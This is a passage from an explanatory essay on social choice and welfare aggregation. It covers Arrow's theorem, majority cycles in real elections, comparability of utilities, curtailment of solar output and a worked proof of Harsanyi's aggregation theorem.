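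Ian Little raised a more basic objection in 1952. If people's tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Someone who agrees can rank the options by people's actual preferences and ignore Arrow's theorem. This is harder for a group that wants to choose a procedure in advance.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) proposes a weaker version of the condition, "Coherent IIA", which lets the result for two candidates change if the other rankings create or strengthen a majority cycle involving them. A corresponding procedure discards the victory with the smallest margin in each cycle. In our example all three margins are equal, so the procedure discards all three victories and leaves x, y and z undefeated. A different weakening of IIA leads to a sum of normalised utilities, which a later section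 discusses.

### Preferences that fit on a line

Majority voting works better if people's preferences share a certain structure. Suppose the options can be arranged on a line, for instance from cheap to expensive, and each person has a favourite and likes options less and less as they get further from it in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters they never produce a majority cycle. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when everyone's favourites are put in order along the line. Any option to its left loses to it, because the median voter and everyone whose favourite is further right form a majority against that option. The same argument works in reverse for options to its right.

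Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that the rankings in Condorcet's cycle are not single-peaked along any line. Single-peaked preferences over three options never put the middle one last, but every option in the cycle is ranked last by someone, since Ann ranks z last, Bob ranks x last, and Cat ranks y last. If Cat preferred y to x, all three rankings would be single-peaked along the line x, y, z. Bob would be the median voter, and y would beat both of the others.

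With an even number of voters, ties can make majority preference intransitive. Bob and Cat on their own have single-peaked preferences on the line y, z, x. They tie on x against y and on y against z, so by transitivity x and z should also tie, but both people prefer z to x. Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

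*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys many other restrictions under which impossibility theorems no longer hold. However, a voting rule can't make people's preferences fit a restriction. When options differ in several respects at once, there is often no single line along which to order them. Even when preferences are single-peaked, majority voting ignores how much people care, so two people with a mild preference outvote one person with a strong one.

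### How often majorities cycle

Cycles are very rare in national elections. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. They found no cycle that left respondents without an overall winner in the 212 parliamentary elections, and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. When they also counted cycles lower in the rankings, they found them in five of about 8,100 sets of three parties or candidates.

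Real ballots tell much the same story. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option by a majority, in elections where voters had ranked the candidates:

| Votes | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.62% |

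The internet polls were small, and some of those without a Condorcet winner may have had ties instead of cycles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found that 13 of 1,171 elections had no Condorcet winner, which is close to the Scottish rate.

The two American exceptions were a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis and a 2022 school board election in Oakland. In Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that the Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared if voters had been able to rank all five candidates.

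Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to voters' preferences being roughly single-peaked on a left–right scale. In the Dutch election of 2017, for example, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents ranked the centrist party D66 below both the conservative VVD and the green party GroenLinks. Two of the three majorities among these parties were only 8 and 15 out of 938 respondents, yet random resampling hardly ever produces a cycle. The easiest way to get one would be to add voters who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, but only about 5 per cent of respondents had that ranking.

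By the same explanation, cycles should be more common where people's preferences don't follow such a scale. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined many kinds of ranking data, including sports results. Overall, 86 per cent of the "elections" had an option that beat every other, and another 8 per cent had one that never lost. In rankings of cities the figures were 37 and 28 per cent, so about a third had neither.

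When people vote on how to divide something valuable, cycles are unavoidable. Suppose three selfish people are sharing a pie. Any division loses to another one, because we can take the share of someone who has some pie and split it between the other two, who will both vote for the change. Many of the decisions for which economists wanted a social ranking, such as how to tax and whom to compensate, are partly about how to divide something, so the election data give little reassurance about them.

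### Giving up transitivity

A group could relax the requirement of a full ranking by requiring only strict social preferences, not indifference, to be transitive. Then x could tie with y and y with z without x tying with z. This weaker requirement is enough to make choices independent of the path taken, and Sen showed that it is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions.

Allan Gibbard then proved that the only rules it adds are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some set of people get their way whenever they all agree, and each member can block any strict group preference they oppose. If the set has one member, that person is a dictator. If it includes everybody, the group ranks one option above another only when everyone does, so the rule is consistent but adds nothing to the Pareto principle. For Ann, Bob and Cat, this rule ranks z above w and ties every other pair.

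Weaker requirements, such as ruling out only cycles, have led to similar results. Sen concluded that some form of the arbitrary power in Arrow's theorem remains as long as some such regularity is required.

### Lotteries as outcomes

Cycles are a problem mainly because a group caught in one has no best option. Brandl and Brandt avoid this by letting the group choose a lottery over the options or, in other applications, divide a budget or a period of time among them. They require preferences over lotteries to be continuous, so that tiny changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference, and convex, which means roughly that if you prefer each of two lotteries to a third, you also prefer any mixture of the two to the third. Hugo Sonnenschein had shown in 1971 that with such preferences there is always a best lottery, even if some of the preferences form a cycle.

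If these preferences also satisfy a condition called symmetry, a function φ can represent them. It assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries, which is positive if the person prefers p to q. Swapping the lotteries changes the sign, and φ is linear in the probabilities of each lottery. In the special case where the person has a vNM utility u, φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q).

Brandl and Brandt impose Pareto and IIA on a rule for aggregating these preferences, and they replace non-dictatorship with anonymity, the stronger requirement that everyone count equally. They prove that if there are at least five options and people may rank them in any way, exactly one rule meets these conditions. This rule, which they call *pairwise utilitarianism*, adds up everyone's φ.

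We can apply the rule to Ann, Bob and Cat, although they have only four options. For any two options, the sum of φ is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. This gives

φ(x, y) = φ(y, z) = φ(z, x) = 1.

Let m be the lottery that gives x, y and z a probability of 1/3 each. Then

φ(m, x) = ⅓φ(x, x) + ⅓φ(y, x) + ⅓φ(z, x) = 0 − ⅓ + ⅓ = 0,

and likewise for y and z. Against w, the lottery wins by ⅓(1 + 1 + 3) = 5/3. The group has no reason to abandon m for any of the options or for any other lottery. Moving w up or down in people's rankings leaves the comparisons among x, y and z as they were, unlike in the Borda count.

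In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The rule selects a budget that is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. This assumes that delegates judge a mixed budget as they would a lottery, without allowing for diminishing returns to spending on any one department.

A companion theorem shows that this apparent route from Arrow's conditions to utilitarianism requires restricting individual preferences. With four or more options, anonymity, Pareto and IIA are compatible only if φ between any two options is 1, 0 or −1 for every person. Each person must then prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result, regardless of how much better it is. Ann was indifferent between y for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of x and a 40 per cent chance of z. Under the new theory she has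 to prefer the lottery because it does better than y six times out of ten, however much she would lose by getting z.

Her preferences must also contain a cycle. Compare these three lotteries, with Ann's ranking x, y, z, w:

| Lottery | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| r | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

If Ann draws from each lottery independently, p gives a better result than q with probability 0.6, and r gives a better result than p with probability 0.6. Between q and r, q does better with probability 0.4 and r with probability 0.36, and otherwise they tie. So she prefers p to q, q to r and r to p. Brandl and Brandt do not see this as a problem, and cite experiments in which people do have such preferences. They also concede that their rule is no more utilitarian than the Borda count, since it adds up votes on pairs of options and ignores how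 strongly individuals feel.

If Ann, Bob and Cat keep their vNM preferences and the group must have vNM preferences too, the same conditions can hold only if each person sorts the options into good and bad and is indifferent between options in the same class. With at least four options, the only possible rule is then approval voting, which ranks each option by the number of people who consider it good.

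## What must be comparable before utilities can be added

In the example of Ann, Bob and Cat, y has the largest sum only because of the units we happened to use for their vNM utilities. Doubling Ann's figures makes x win and doubling Cat's makes z win, without changing anyone's preferences. Adding a constant to one person's figures doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes every total by the same amount. So before we add the three columns, we need to know how big Ann's unit is compared with Bob's and Cat's.

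### Rescalings that carry no information

Sen turned this observation into a general method in 1970. He replaced Arrow's lists of rankings with tables of utilities like the one for Ann, Bob and Cat. A rule in his framework takes any such table and returns a social ranking. Before choosing a rule, we have to say which changes to a table only relabel the utilities, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit relabels temperatures. The social ranking must be the same before and after any such change. For example, if utilities carry only rankings, we may apply any increasing function to each person's column, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

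Sen proved that vNM utilities do not escape the theorem, even though they carry more than rankings, as long as each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explain why in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Comparing one gain with another takes at least three measurements, and IIA allows only two. When we rank x against y, we may use only 10 and 6 from Ann's column. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 4 turns these into 1 and 0, but we can turn 1,000 and 999 into 1 and 0 in the same way, so the only information left is that Ann prefers x. We also cannot use her indifference between y and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of x and z otherwise, because it depends on her figure for z, which IIA excludes. Separate vNM scales therefore reduce to rankings, and one person must be a dictator.

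### What each kind of comparison permits

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, set out the main possibilities for engineers who automate the sharing of water, roads and electricity. Besides Pareto and IIA, the paper assumes continuity, which means that tiny changes in the figures can't reverse a clear ranking. The table below restates the possibilities for utilities instead of costs. Its last column applies each rule to x, y, z and the option v from earlier, which gives each person 4.

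| What we can compare between people | Rescalings that must not matter | Rules that remain | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | The same increasing function for everyone | Utility of the worst-off person, given an equity condition | v |
| Nothing, though each person has a vNM scale | A separate unit and zero for each person | Dictatorship, or a product of gains if we allow a benchmark | Depends on the dictator or benchmark |
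| Gains and losses | A common unit, separate zeros | Weighted sum | y, with equal weights |
| Levels, gains and losses | A common unit and a common zero | Mean plus a term for inequality | y or v |

Suppose first that we can tell who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. Taking the square root of every figure then keeps all the information we have. But it reverses the order of the sums, from 16 for y and 12 for v to about 5.6 for y and 6 for v, so we can't use sums. If it also doesn't matter which person gets which figure, the remaining rules each depend on only one position, such as the worst-off person, the median or the best-off. Hall and colleagues choose among these with an equity condition, which says that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one must never make things socially worse if it leaves their order unchanged. Only the rule based on the worst-off position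 satisfies this condition. That rule, called maximin and associated with the philosopher John Rawls, selects v because each of the other options leaves somebody with 0.

d'Aspremont and Gevers study a version called leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. It puts y above x and x above z, because the second-worst-off people have 6, 5 and 4. Both versions are extreme. Option v would still win if y gave Ann and Bob a million each.

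With separate vNM scales, we can avoid dictatorship by relaxing IIA a little and letting the ranking also depend on one fixed benchmark outcome. We can then rank outcomes by the product of everyone's gains over the benchmark, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash. If the benchmark is at −2 on each person's scale, y scores 8 × 12 × 2 = 192 and v scores 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. Doubling Ann's figures, including her benchmark, doubles every product, so v stays ahead. The choice of benchmark can change the winner, and a later section discusses how to choose it.

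If gains and losses are comparable but levels are not, we may subtract 5 from all of Ann's figures. The order of the sums stays the same, but the lowest figure for v drops to −1, below the lowest for x and y, so maximin no longer selects v. Ranking by the sum doesn't require comparable levels, but a rule that protects the worst-off does, because levels determine who the worst-off are.

When both levels and differences are comparable, the framework permits many compromises between the mean and the worst-off person's utility. One is to give weight 1 − γ to the mean and γ to the worst-off person's utility. Option y has a mean of about 5.3 and leaves Cat with 0, while v has a mean and a minimum of 4, so v ranks above y when γ exceeds a quarter. The framework doesn't determine γ. More comparability means that fewer rescalings count as relabellings, so more rules are available. Someone who can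 compare levels as well as units therefore can't defend the sum by saying that the information allows no other rule.

### Why comparable units lead to a sum

d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted an argument of the mathematician John Milnor to show that, under four conditions, the unweighted sum is the only possible rule. They are IIA, anonymity (exchanging people's names makes no difference), comparable units with arbitrary zeros, and a strong form of Pareto, on which an option ranks higher if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. IIA and strong Pareto together imply that nothing about an option matters except its list of utilities. We can therefore compare lists directly, including ones that no available option produces.

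Option x has the list (10, 0, 5). An imaginary option, which is y with one unit less for Bob, has the list (6, 9, 0). Both lists add up to 15.

1. Names don't matter, so we can put each list in increasing order. This gives (0, 5, 10) and (0, 6, 9).
2. Zeros are arbitrary, so in each position we can subtract the smaller of the two figures from both. This gives (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).
3. Reordering gives (0, 0, 1) twice, so x and the imaginary option tie.

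Option y is better for Bob than the imaginary option and the same for Ann and Cat, so y ranks above it and, by transitivity, above x. Repeating these steps reduces any two lists with equal totals to the same list, so options with equal totals tie, and otherwise the option with the larger total ranks higher. Without anonymity, people can have different weights, so Hall and colleagues state the result as a weighted sum.

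The proof only subtracts amounts from people's utilities and never multiplies them. The result depends mostly on the second step, which assumes that utility levels can't be compared between people. An egalitarian will object to that step, because subtracting different amounts from different people changes who is worst off. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the condition about zeros already makes the sum insensitive to how utility levels are distributed, and that comparing units but not levels may seem less natural than comparing both. The theorem is a good reply to someone who accepts comparisons of gains but doubts that gains have to be added, but it gives an egalitarian no reason to give up comparing levels.

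### Turning down solar panels

Hall and colleagues use the framework to decide which households' solar output a grid operator should curtail, or turn down. When many households feed electricity into the same local network, limits on current and voltage can force the operator to curtail some of them. Hall and colleagues cite an estimate that California loses about 9 per cent of the potential output of new large solar plants to curtailment. If household i could generate p̄ᵢ but generates only xᵢ, its loss is θᵢ(p̄ᵢ − xᵢ), where θᵢ is its loss for each kilowatt curtailed.

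Three rules in common use correspond to three rows of the table of comparisons. We can see the differences between them with two houses that could each generate 10 kilowatts. Suppose that power from the far end of the line takes up twice as much of the network's limit, so that x₁ + 2x₂ can be at most 12. If both houses lose the same amount per kilowatt, the rules give these outputs:

| Rule | Near house | Far house | Total |
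|---|---|---|---|
| Least total curtailment (sum) | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Smallest worst curtailment (maximin) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Largest product of outputs (Nash) | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The sum favours the near house because its power uses less of the limit. But if the far house loses three times as much per kilowatt, perhaps because it has a better tariff, the cheapest solution is to shut off the near house and take 6 kilowatts from the far one. The solution switches when the far house's loss per kilowatt exceeds twice the near house's. An operator who doesn't know whether it does can't tell which house the sum favours.

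The Nash rule gives the same answer in either case. It multiplies the houses' gains over full curtailment, where a house generates nothing. House i gains θᵢxᵢ, so the product is θ₁θ₂x₁x₂. The two θs multiply the score of every allocation by the same number, so the allocation of 6 and 3 remains the best. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) uses the same property to measure how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. In its example, rescaling one player's utility changes the loss measured by the sum but not the loss measured by the Nash product.

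Hall and colleagues recommend that designers publish their assumption about comparability along with the rule. An operator might adopt the equal-weight sum because all the households have identical panels and tariffs, or the Nash rule because their sensitivities to curtailment are private. Households could then challenge the assumption. But two losses can be comparable even if the operator doesn't know how they compare. The far house loses a definite amount of money whether or not the operator has seen its contract. An operator with no idea which house loses more could give both the same expected θ and minimise the expected total cost, which again gives 10 and 1 kilowatts. The Nash rule gives up 2 of the 11 kilowatts so that the far house gets a larger share, which fairness might justify but ignorance alone doesn't.

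### Ranking by a sum without there being a sum

Nebel argues in *The Sum of Well-Being* that being able to rank options by adding numbers doesn't show that people have a total well-being in the way they have a total weight. We can rank people by the logarithms of their heights, and the ranking will be the same in inches and metres, but that doesn't show that there is any such thing as the logarithm of a person's height. Temperatures also don't add up to a total, since two buckets of water at 2 °C don't have a combined temperature of 4 °C.

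When a group's membership is fixed, adding utilities amounts to adding gains and losses. Suppose the figures in the example measure well-being in comparable units. In moving from x to y, Ann loses 4, Bob gains 10 and Cat loses 5, for a net gain of 1. Each person's zero point cancels out of these differences, so we never need to add one person's level of well-being to another's.

The zero matters when the options contain different numbers of people. Suppose under y a fourth person, Dan, could come into existence with a figure of 1, without changing the others' figures. The total rises from 16 to 17. If we move the zero up by 2, every figure falls by 2, and the totals become 10 without Dan and 9 with him. To say whether Dan adds to the total, we need a true zero. Philosophers have proposed several, including the value of a life that never gets better or worse and the value of never existing.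 Nebel replies that calling a level zero does not make it a true zero, just as water at 0 °C still contains heat.

For length, the zero comes from a physical operation. We can lay rod a end to end with rod b to make a longer rod, a ∘ b. Measurement theorists have shown that lengths can be added if comparisons between rods satisfy five conditions. The comparisons must be complete and transitive, and it must not matter how we group the rods when we join several. Adding the same rod to both sides must not change which side is longer, a condition called *independence* (no relation to IIA). The last condition, the Archimedean one, rules out rods that are infinitely longer than others. Numbers u then exist such that

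u(a ∘ b) = u(a) + u(b),

and they are unique except for the choice of unit. Nobody has to pick the zero, because it belongs to whatever makes no difference when we add it.

Nebel looks for an operation that could do the same for well-being. We might join stretches of life, so that the sum of your well-being and mine is the value of one long life made from pieces as good as yours and mine. Independence then requires that the order of the pieces not matter. But many people think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain equally good parts. The Archimedean condition also implies that enough barely worthwhile moments would be better than any wonderful life.

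Putting lives side by side in a population avoids these problems, but we then have to say in what respect we are comparing populations. If we ask which is better, egalitarians will reject independence, since adding the same group to both populations can create inequality in only one. If we ask which contains more well-being, we have assumed the sum that we wanted to explain. If we ask which is better for its own members, a small population of excellent lives seems to rank above a vast population of mediocre lives, whereas the sum would favour the vast one if it were large enough.

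The philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested imagining that you had to live everyone's life, one after another. This requires that one person could live, say, Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's, which some theories of personal identity rule out. It also implies that if your life is good, living it a thousand times would be better for you than living it once.

The last way of adding well-being that Nebel considers is to combine facts. Some facts, such as that you are happy now, may be good for you in the most basic way. To add your well-being to mine, we find facts that are as good as the ones about you and me, but that could all be true of one person without interacting to create further good or harm. This allows the shape of a life to matter, because the fact that a life goes downhill can count as a separate bad. But it assumes that we can always find enough facts that don't interact, which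 is doubtful if what matters most is how the parts of a life fit together.

Nebel concludes that whether a sum of well-being exists depends on what is good for people. This affects population ethics more than it affects Ann, Bob and Cat. If well-being has no true zero, Sen's framework requires the ranking to stay the same wherever we put the zero. Given some modest further assumptions, adding a person then makes things better if that person's well-being is above the average and worse if it is below. Adding people with slightly less horrible lives to a world where every life is horrible would therefore be an improvement. Nebel finds this unacceptable and thinks we must either find a true zero or give up Sen's requirement.

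The requirement is still open to question. In other work, Nebel develops a framework without numbers that separates real changes in well-being from changes of unit. The social ranking should stay the same if Ann's figures double because we rewrote her scale, but perhaps it should change if they double because everything now matters twice as much to her. In Sen's framework both cases produce the same table, so any rule has to treat them alike.

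Even if utilities had a true zero as well as a common unit, the sum would not be the only rule available. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) lists the rules available in that case, which include sums of powers, such as the sum of square roots. Changing the unit multiplies all the roots by the same number, so the order of the totals stays the same. The sum of square roots gives priority to people who have less, and it selects v.

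### Can anyone make the comparisons?

Robbins held that no observation could settle whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. Arrow went further, writing in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes this statement and contrasts it with the economist John Harsanyi's defence of such comparisons in 1955. The two objections need different answers, because many statements that we can't verify still mean something. Most people would understand the claim that someone with severe burns is suffering more than someone with a stubbed toe.

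Harsanyi's answer to Robbins was that scientists don't normally assume hidden differences. If two people behave alike in every observable way, it is unwarranted to suppose that one of them secretly feels everything ten times as strongly. This is reasonable for people who are alike, but it helps less with people whose tastes and reactions visibly differ, which is where we most need a rate of exchange between their utilities.

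For those cases Harsanyi relied on an observer who imagines being other people. She asks whether she would rather be Ann with option x or Bob with option y, taking on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Economists call her answers extended preferences, and if they satisfy the vNM axioms, they put everyone's utilities on one scale. Suppose she must choose between x and y before a fair coin decides whether she will be Ann or Bob. Moving from x to y lowers Ann's utility by 4 of her units and raises Bob's by 10 of his. If the observer is indifferent, Ann's 4 units are worth as much as Bob's 10, so we should multiply Ann's figures by 2.5 before adding them to Bob's.

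Another observer might choose a different rate. Harsanyi argued that this disagreement would disappear if we described the positions fully enough, because anyone subject to the same causes, such as biology and upbringing, would have the same preferences. The philosopher John Broome objected that this confuses the cause of a preference with its object. Although Bob might well have had Ann's preferences if he had had her upbringing, he and Ann, as they are now, may still disagree about whether it is better to be Ann with her upbringing or Bob with his. Unless some further argument shows that one observer is right, extended preferences give us a rate of exchange for each observer instead of one for everyone.

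Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to do without observers. They quote Arrow, from an interview published in 1987: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." To find something to add, they look for a change that we can apply to any option and that each person values equally wherever we apply it. If t units of the change always raise everyone's utility by t, the utilities have a common unit. Money is an example if an extra dollar is worth the same to each person however much they already have. Caradonna and Raines prove that when such a unit exists, conditions like those of d'Aspremont and Gevers again lead to the sum.

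With lotteries, the change can be a shift of probability from one outcome to another that everyone prefers. Ann, Bob and Cat all prefer z to w. A complete shift from w to z is worth 10 to Ann, 1 to Bob and 6 to Cat, so we divide their figures by these amounts. Option y then wins with about 10.6, against 5.7 for z and 1.8 for x. All three also prefer an equal chance of x, y and z to w. That shift is worth about 15.3 to Ann, 1.7 to Bob and 1 to Cat. If we use it as the unit, z wins with 12.4, against 6.4 for y and 5.7 for x.

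Both units meet the definition. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between such units requires further economic or ethical grounds, and they don't claim to measure what people feel. Sometimes no common unit exists, as when selfish people divide a fixed amount of something, because no change benefits everybody. Their definition is therefore a useful test of whether a set of utilities can consistently be treated as having the same unit, but it doesn't answer Robbins's objection.

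Some familiar sums fail the test. Economists often convert each household's situation into money, using the amount it would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is. Caradonna and Raines compare two taxes that raise the same revenue from three households, one of which has twice the income of the others and spends 80 per cent of it on the first good. The sum of the money amounts is higher when the second good is taxed, but no common unit fits the three money measures. A proportional increase in all consumption does work as a common unit, and the sum is then higher when the first good is taxed. Whether a one per cent loss of consumption should count equally for all three households, as it does on this scale, is an ethical question. In money, it counts at least two and a half times as much for the rich household.

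Comparing utilities can also change how we judge voting rules. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that comparing voters' utilities is legitimate, and that strategic voting is beneficial if we judge elections by total utility. The Borda count for Ann, Bob and Cat seems to bear this out. Honest votes elect z, with a total of 14. Ann can cause a three-way tie by ranking z last, and if a random draw settles it, the expected total is 15. But if we double Cat's figures, Ann's strategic vote lowers the expected total from 24 to 20, so the case for strategic voting depends on first finding the right units.

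### Whether people use well-being scales alike

Surveys of well-being ask people directly for a number, usually a rating of their satisfaction with life on a scale such as 0 to 10. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) describes a long-standing doubt about whether a 6 from one person means the same as a 6 from another, or from the same person a year earlier. One reason to expect that it does is that people who answer a vague question want to be understood, so they may try to use the scale as they think everyone else will.

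Researchers can test whether people use rating scales in the same way by asking them all to rate the same thing. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 3,350 people on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The survey included calibration questions meant to have the same objective answer for everyone. Respondents used the scales in substantially different ways, and the differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. A gap between two groups' average answers may therefore come partly from how the groups use the scales.

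According to The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, the study uses two numbers to describe how each person answers on a scale. The "shifter" is where the person centres the scale, and the "stretcher" is how widely they spread their answers. These correspond to the separate zeros and units in Sen's framework. Suppose Ann rates two situations 4 and 8, and Bob rates the same two 5 and 7. If they see the situations alike, one point on Bob's scale is worth two on Ann's. A policy that raises Ann's answer by one point and lowers Bob's by one leaves the sum of their answers unchanged, although Bob loses twice as much as Ann gains. If only their shifters differed, the sum of the changes would be correct.

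Reviewers welcomed the method. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, Kaiser called it a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. Adjusting the answers would still not fully resolve Robbins's doubt. Calibration shows how people turn what they perceive into numbers, but two people who use numbers the same way could still differ in how strongly they feel.

Another approach uses vignettes (short descriptions of fictitious people's lives). In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants rated the lives in vignettes from 0 to 10 and also chose between gambles over those lives. One group made these choices before giving any ratings, so that the ratings wouldn't influence them. The choices reveal vNM preferences over the lives, and researchers can use the ratings to control for differences in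 how people use the scale. But people may also disagree about how good the lives are. If Bob rates a life with chronic pain at 3 and Ann rates it at 5, he may use lower numbers than she does, or he may think that pain is worse. If he thinks pain is worse, an adjustment that attributes the whole gap to scale use would remove a real difference between them.

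## Harsanyi's theorem: from consistent choice under risk to a sum

In 1955 Harsanyi gave an argument for the sum based on choice under risk. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cat and their group each rank the same lotteries in line with the vNM axioms, and the group's ranking satisfies ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem* is that the group then ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the three people's vNM utilities. None of these conditions involves a sum or a comparison of one person's gain with another's loss. The weights have to fit the group's ranking of every pair of lotteries, unlike the weights in the ruler argument.

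### The proof

Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be vNM utilities for Ann, Bob and Cat, and let W be a vNM utility for the group. Harsanyi's original proof used a mild version of ex ante Pareto called *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the result, there are then numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and b such that, for every lottery p,

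W(p) = a₁u₁(p) + a₂u₂(p) + a₃u₃(p) + b.

We can prove this in four steps.

1. If two lotteries give Ann, Bob and Cat the same expected utilities, all three are indifferent between them, so the group is too. W therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities, and we can write it as f(u₁, u₂, u₃) for some function f.
2. Take two lotteries with utility lists s and t, and let a fair coin decide between them. Each person's expected utility is the average of their two figures, so the new list is ½s + ½t. W is also an expected value, so f(½s + ½t) = ½f(s) + ½f(t). The same holds for coins with any other bias.
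3. Pick one lottery as a reference and put the zero of every scale there, including the group's. Tossing a coin between s and t gives the list ½(s + t). Tossing a coin between s + t and the reference gives the same list. By step 2, ½f(s) + ½f(t) = ½f(s + t), so f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t). Mixing s with the reference also shows that f(λs) = λf(s) for any probability λ.
4. Any list (r, s, t) is (r, 0, 0) + (0, s, 0) + (0, 0, t), so f(r, s, t) = r f(1, 0, 0) + s f(0, 1, 0) + t f(0, 0, 1). The three values of f on the right are the weights. Moving the zeros back to where they were adds the constant b.

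The addition comes from the two coin tosses in step 3. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an example in which Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither likes coconuts. In the first toss, either both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. In the second, one gets the fruit they like and the other gets a coconut. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so the group must be indifferent between them. It follows that the value of pleasing both is the value of pleasing Ann plus the value of pleasing Bob. Someone who cares about equal results might prefer the first toss, which never leaves one person better off than the other, but Pareto indifference rules out that preference.

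Steps 3 and 4 assume that the group can reach lists such as (r, 0, 0), where only Ann's result differs from the reference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on such an assumption without stating it, as Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Later proofs don't need it, but their algebra is harder and the weights may not be unique.

### Signs of the weights

Pareto indifference does not determine the signs of the weights. With only the options x, y, z and w, the condition never applies, because no two different lotteries over these four give all three people the same expected utilities. It therefore leaves the group's ranking completely open. For example, the group could be indifferent among x, y and z but like w best, although everyone prefers z to w. Weights of −5, −5 and −6 represent this ranking, with scores of −80 for x, y and z and 11 for w.

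Stronger conditions are needed to make the group side with its members:

| Condition on the group's ranking | Weights |
|---|---|
| If everyone is indifferent between p and q, so is the group | Any sign |
| If everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the group | Can all be zero or positive |
| As above, and if someone also strictly prefers p, so does the group | Can all be positive |

The table uses the word "can" because several sets of weights may represent the same ranking. If Bob and Cat had identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1 would have the same effect as weights of 3 and −1. Fleurbaey and Mongin state that the weights are unique only when no person's utility is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant.

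The Pareto condition for strict preferences, which this subject usually takes as basic, is enough to give weights that are zero or positive, provided everyone strictly prefers some option z to some option w. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on an AI forum, shows that this condition implies Pareto indifference. If everyone is indifferent between p and q, we can mix a small chance of z into p and the same chance of w into q. Everyone then prefers the first mixture, so the group must too. This holds however small the chance is, and vNM preferences are continuous, so the group must rank p at least as high as q. Swapping z and w shows that it must also rank q at least as high as p.

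These conditions rule out many attractive ways to protect the worst-off. Recall option v, which gives each person 4, and the lottery with an equal chance of x, y and z, which gives them about 5.3, 4.7 and 5. All three prefer the lottery. A group that maximises the expected utility of whoever turns out worst off values v at 4 and the lottery at 0, because each of x, y and z leaves somebody with 0. It therefore chooses v against everyone's wishes. The group could instead look at the person with the lowest *expected* utility. Then it prefers the lottery to v, but it also prefers the lottery to each of x, y and z for certain, and no expected-utility maximiser can prefer a mixture to everything in it. (Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair society may reasonably have such preferences, an objection that a later section examines.)

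*Total utilitarianism is fine*, another forum post, interprets the result as a ban on extra caution: the group should combine its members' attitudes to risk and add none of its own, so it may favour equality only as far as they favour certainty. This fairly describes what the conditions imply, but as an argument against egalitarians it assumes what they deny. They object to the lottery because somebody is sure to end up with 0, even if all three people were willing to take the gamble.

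### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published another argument in 1953. In it, an observer has an equal chance of becoming Ann, Bob or Cat, with that person's tastes, and must rank the options. The argument assumes that she satisfies the vNM axioms and that she would rank lotteries as Ann does if she knew she would become Ann. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the second assumption the Principle of Acceptance, and report that Harsanyi mentioned it only in a footnote in 1955 and stated it fully in 1977.

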